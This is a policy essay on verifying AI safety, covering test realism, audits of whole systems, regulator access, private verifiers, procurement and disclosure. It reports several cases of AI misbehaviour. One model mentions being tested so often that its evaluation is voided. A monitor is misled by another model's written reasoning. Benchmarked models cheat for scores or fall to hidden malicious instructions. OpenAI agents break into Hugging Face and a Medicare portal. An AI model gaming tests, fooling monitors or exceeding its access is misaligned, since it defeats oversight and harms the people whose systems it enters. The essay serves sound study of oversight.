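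*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable. A law requiring a pass certificate before release would have put that evaluator under pressure to issue one anyway.

OpenAI's approach is to make tests more realistic and to combine them with monitoring of real use and with AI agents that search for bad behaviour. Monitoring lets a provider compare how a model behaved in tests with how it later behaved for customers. But most of this evidence comes after release, and none comes from downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

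### Testing the parts and the whole

An AI scribe consists of a model, a prompt, filters, a template and often a second model that checks the first. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that most audits test either the model alone or the finished product without examining its parts. Testing the model alone misses what the other parts do to its output, while testing only the finished product can reveal a fault but often not which part caused it or who should repair it.

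In one example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. One component adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the case as a crisis, and a model writes a reply to match, so a moment of stress leads to a formal report. Each component may have done roughly what its maker designed it to do, so testing each one separately might not have revealed the problem.

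Using two models that tend to miss the same errors can have a similar effect. Suppose a scribe's model leaves a drug out of 2 percent of notes, and a checking model catches 90 percent of such errors in a separate test. If the checker did as well on the scribe's notes, 0.2 percent of them would still lack a drug. But if it shares the first model's weaknesses and catches only half of the actual omissions, 1 percent would, or five times as many.

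Adding information to a safety check can also make it worse. In a British simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. It missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions, but 51 percent when it also saw the other model's written reasoning. A plausible explanation in that reasoning may have misled it, though OpenAI did not explain the result or report how many records the comparison used. Reading the reasoning helped monitors in other experiments, so a safety check has to be tested with the models and information it will actually use.

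Testing every combination would take a lot of work. Five models, four prompts and three templates make 60 combinations, and each model update adds 12 more. A scribe company could at least test the combination it sells. Neumann and Singh want audits of whole systems to supplement tests of models, since neither can replace the other. Each company would also have to record which version of its part it used, so that an investigator could recreate the product that generated a particular note.

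### Who gets to test

AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. But it can't legally compel companies to share their models, so it relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of its pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so for one of its models (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). AISI tested the next version.

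A company can also limit a test without refusing it. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models when processing the full written reasoning of OpenAI's models. AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. An examiner that depends on a company's own tools may also miss the same problems the company does. The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because it can order a provider to give it access.

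The British government wants more independent checking. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* listed independent checks on developers among four principles for a G20 agreement, and announced that AISI would publish proposed international standards. The standards will be voluntary, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a letter from AISI to the prime minister. The letter also warned that developers now set their own limits on acceptable risk, and that outsiders often can't check whether they keep to them.

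AISI wrote in the letter that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Even with good access, a verifier can confirm only that a company uses the best available methods, not that those methods are enough.

### Private verifiers that compete for clients

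Governments often can't match the salaries AI companies pay or update their rules as fast as the technology changes. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a way to address this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcome it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private verifiers to work out how companies should achieve it. AI companies would have to hire one of these verifiers, which would compete for clients and so have a reason to find cheaper and better ways to test a model.

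Verifiers would also have a reason to be lenient. Suppose a strict verifier would delay a release by a month and cost the provider $100 million. The provider would pay an extra $5 million for a more lenient verifier. If the government has a 10 percent chance of catching the lenient verifier, the penalty has to exceed $50 million to make leniency unprofitable. A small firm may not have $50 million to lose, and its licence may not be worth that much.

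An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors may report falsely when the companies they inspect choose and pay them, and that better rules can reduce the problem. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied factories that hired their own pollution auditors. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 percent. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Later they also paid auditors for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, and the factories polluted less.

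AI regulators could copy most of this by assigning the verifier at random, collecting the fee through a levy and having a second team repeat some of the tests. The repeat tests would be harder to interpret than pollution readings, because two competent teams can get different results from the same model. Random assignment also needs several qualified verifiers that don't depend on the companies for other work, and there are still few of them.

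Europe already has a market of this kind for medical devices. The maker of a riskier device chooses and pays a notified body, an organisation, usually private, that a government has authorised to assess devices. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with the same flaws as a recalled one, and found a notified body willing to approve it. The EU then tightened its supervision of these bodies and required surprise visits to manufacturers. This left too few bodies for the work, and the EU had to extend its deadlines. If an AI scribe counts as high-risk under the AI Act, its maker will normally use the same system.

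American law has not gone as far for general-purpose models. Illinois leaves developers to hire their own auditors. SB 813, a 2025 California bill that stalled in committee, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and its early version gave certified developers some protection from lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers for the largest developers. Saxena quotes Representative Sam Liccardo's view that both large developers and safety advocates already support outside audits. Until Congress acts, the auditors that six companies agreed to hire under the White House accord don't need a federal licence.

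Hadfield and Clark's proposal works best when the government can count the outcome it cares about. For example, it could count serious errors per 1,000 notes and revoke the licence of a verifier whose clients did badly. Waiting to count catastrophes would be too late, since the first could be the one the system was meant to prevent. For those risks the government would have to judge the verifier's methods, which requires much of the expertise it hoped to buy from the market. Inspections by insurers would not fill this gap, because policy limits cap how much insurers can lose.

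### Buying the safer model

A large buyer can reward safety even without a law. Suppose a public health service tests the AI scribes offered for a contract and, when comparing bids, adds $1 million to the price for every serious error per 1,000 notes. A scribe that costs $18 million and makes three serious errors per 1,000 notes would count as $21 million. It would lose to one that costs $20 million and makes 0.5 errors per 1,000 notes, which would count as $20.5 million. The winning company would earn money from being safer, and could afford to pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes.

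Current purchasing rules mostly require documents. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain information from sellers of language models, such as a usage policy and a document describing the model. The memo was mainly about making models truthful and politically neutral, and it set no minimum safety score. In Europe, a group of public buyers has published voluntary contract clauses that a hospital can use to demand documentation and a right to audit. But these clauses bind the company that sells the scribe, which must get the same promises from its model provider. NHS England keeps a registry of scribe suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves.

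Trout and colleagues recommend that professional bodies accredit auditors and that governments recognise effective private standards in their purchasing rules. This would save each hospital from designing its own tests. But everyone might then rely on one standard, and providers might train their models to pass it.

Purchasing can also punish caution, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so a provider can't assume that governments will reward every safety restriction.

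Independent comparisons can help buyers somewhat. The AI security company Gray Swan rates leading models on 17 criteria, and Dir.bg's *Изкуственият интелект се научи да мами* reports very large differences between them. In tests of whether models cheat to get a better score, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 percent. Attacks using hidden malicious instructions succeeded 2.3 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 percent against an Nvidia model. Gray Swan developed some new tests with Nvidia, so the Nvidia model's poor score is mildly reassuring about Gray Swan's independence.

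A single safety grade would hide these differences. An AI scribe that reads patients' emails needs strong protection against malicious instructions, while one that only transcribes speech needs less. Application developers need the separate scores, with enough detail to judge whether the tests resemble their own products, but the AI Act does not clearly give them a right to this information. Providers of the most advanced models already have to test for systemic risks, so sharing a suitable summary with customers would take little extra work, though they might have to leave out details that would help attackers.

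Providers are disclosing less than such buyers need. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project of researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 for what they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, though not all of the fall reflects greater secrecy, because the researchers changed some questions and added companies. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies revealed least about training data, computing power, and how people used their models after release.

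These scores measure how much a company discloses, so IBM's 95 doesn't show that its models are safer than its rivals'. A company that published terrible test results could also score well.

### Do duties change what companies do?

Most studies of AI companies' promises measure what the companies publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept promises from 2023 and 2024. On average, the companies scored a little over half of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but a year later its agents broke into Hugging Face. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero, though some may have had good security that they sensibly kept secret.

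Safety frameworks are more detailed, but many are still weak as written. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Most of these companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework, and that promise probably led them to do so. The grades don't show whether the companies follow their frameworks, or whether following them makes a model safer.

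Outsiders can learn more when they see internal evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the danger from AI that speeds up AI research, among other risks. In a November review, the evaluator METR concluded that the report had understated how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating. In a separate assessment using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic kept most of the evidence METR had found most informative out of the public version because it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, though that is still better than having only the company's.

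Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, criticises Anthropic for deciding that the speed-up it had observed did not reach the threshold in its safety policy, despite METR's estimate of about 1.9 times. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. METR's work may have influenced this decision, as may securities law, which punishes companies for misleading investors. The sequence of events doesn't show how much each mattered, and the new declaration doesn't by itself make Anthropic's models safer.

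A company can have safety paperwork and still be slow to act, as OpenAI was in Australia. In June 2026 one of its agents broke into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurer. Information Age reported in November that nobody told the government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI may have known about the breach for less than three months, since it may not have noticed it immediately. It had already published a safety framework and signed the EU's Code of Practice. But incident reports under the Code go to the AI Office, and those under California's law go to a state agency, so neither would have gone directly to the Australian government. A duty to tell the victim would fill this gap, and a regulator could check compliance by comparing the date a company discovered a breach with the date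 it told the victim.

No study yet seems to isolate how a model-level duty affects model safety. The main laws are very new, and the providers they cover sell the same models almost everywhere, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Any sample would also be small, since only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, whereas the researchers in Gujarat could compare hundreds of factories.

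Researchers could still learn something about whether a legal duty works by comparing risks the law addresses, such as help with cyberattacks, with risks it mostly ignores, such as leaving drugs out of clinical notes. They could run the same secret tests for both groups of risks on each new model. If the duty works, progress on the first group should speed up relative to progress on the second after the duty begins. AISI or the AI Office could start recording the results now, before more of the laws take effect.
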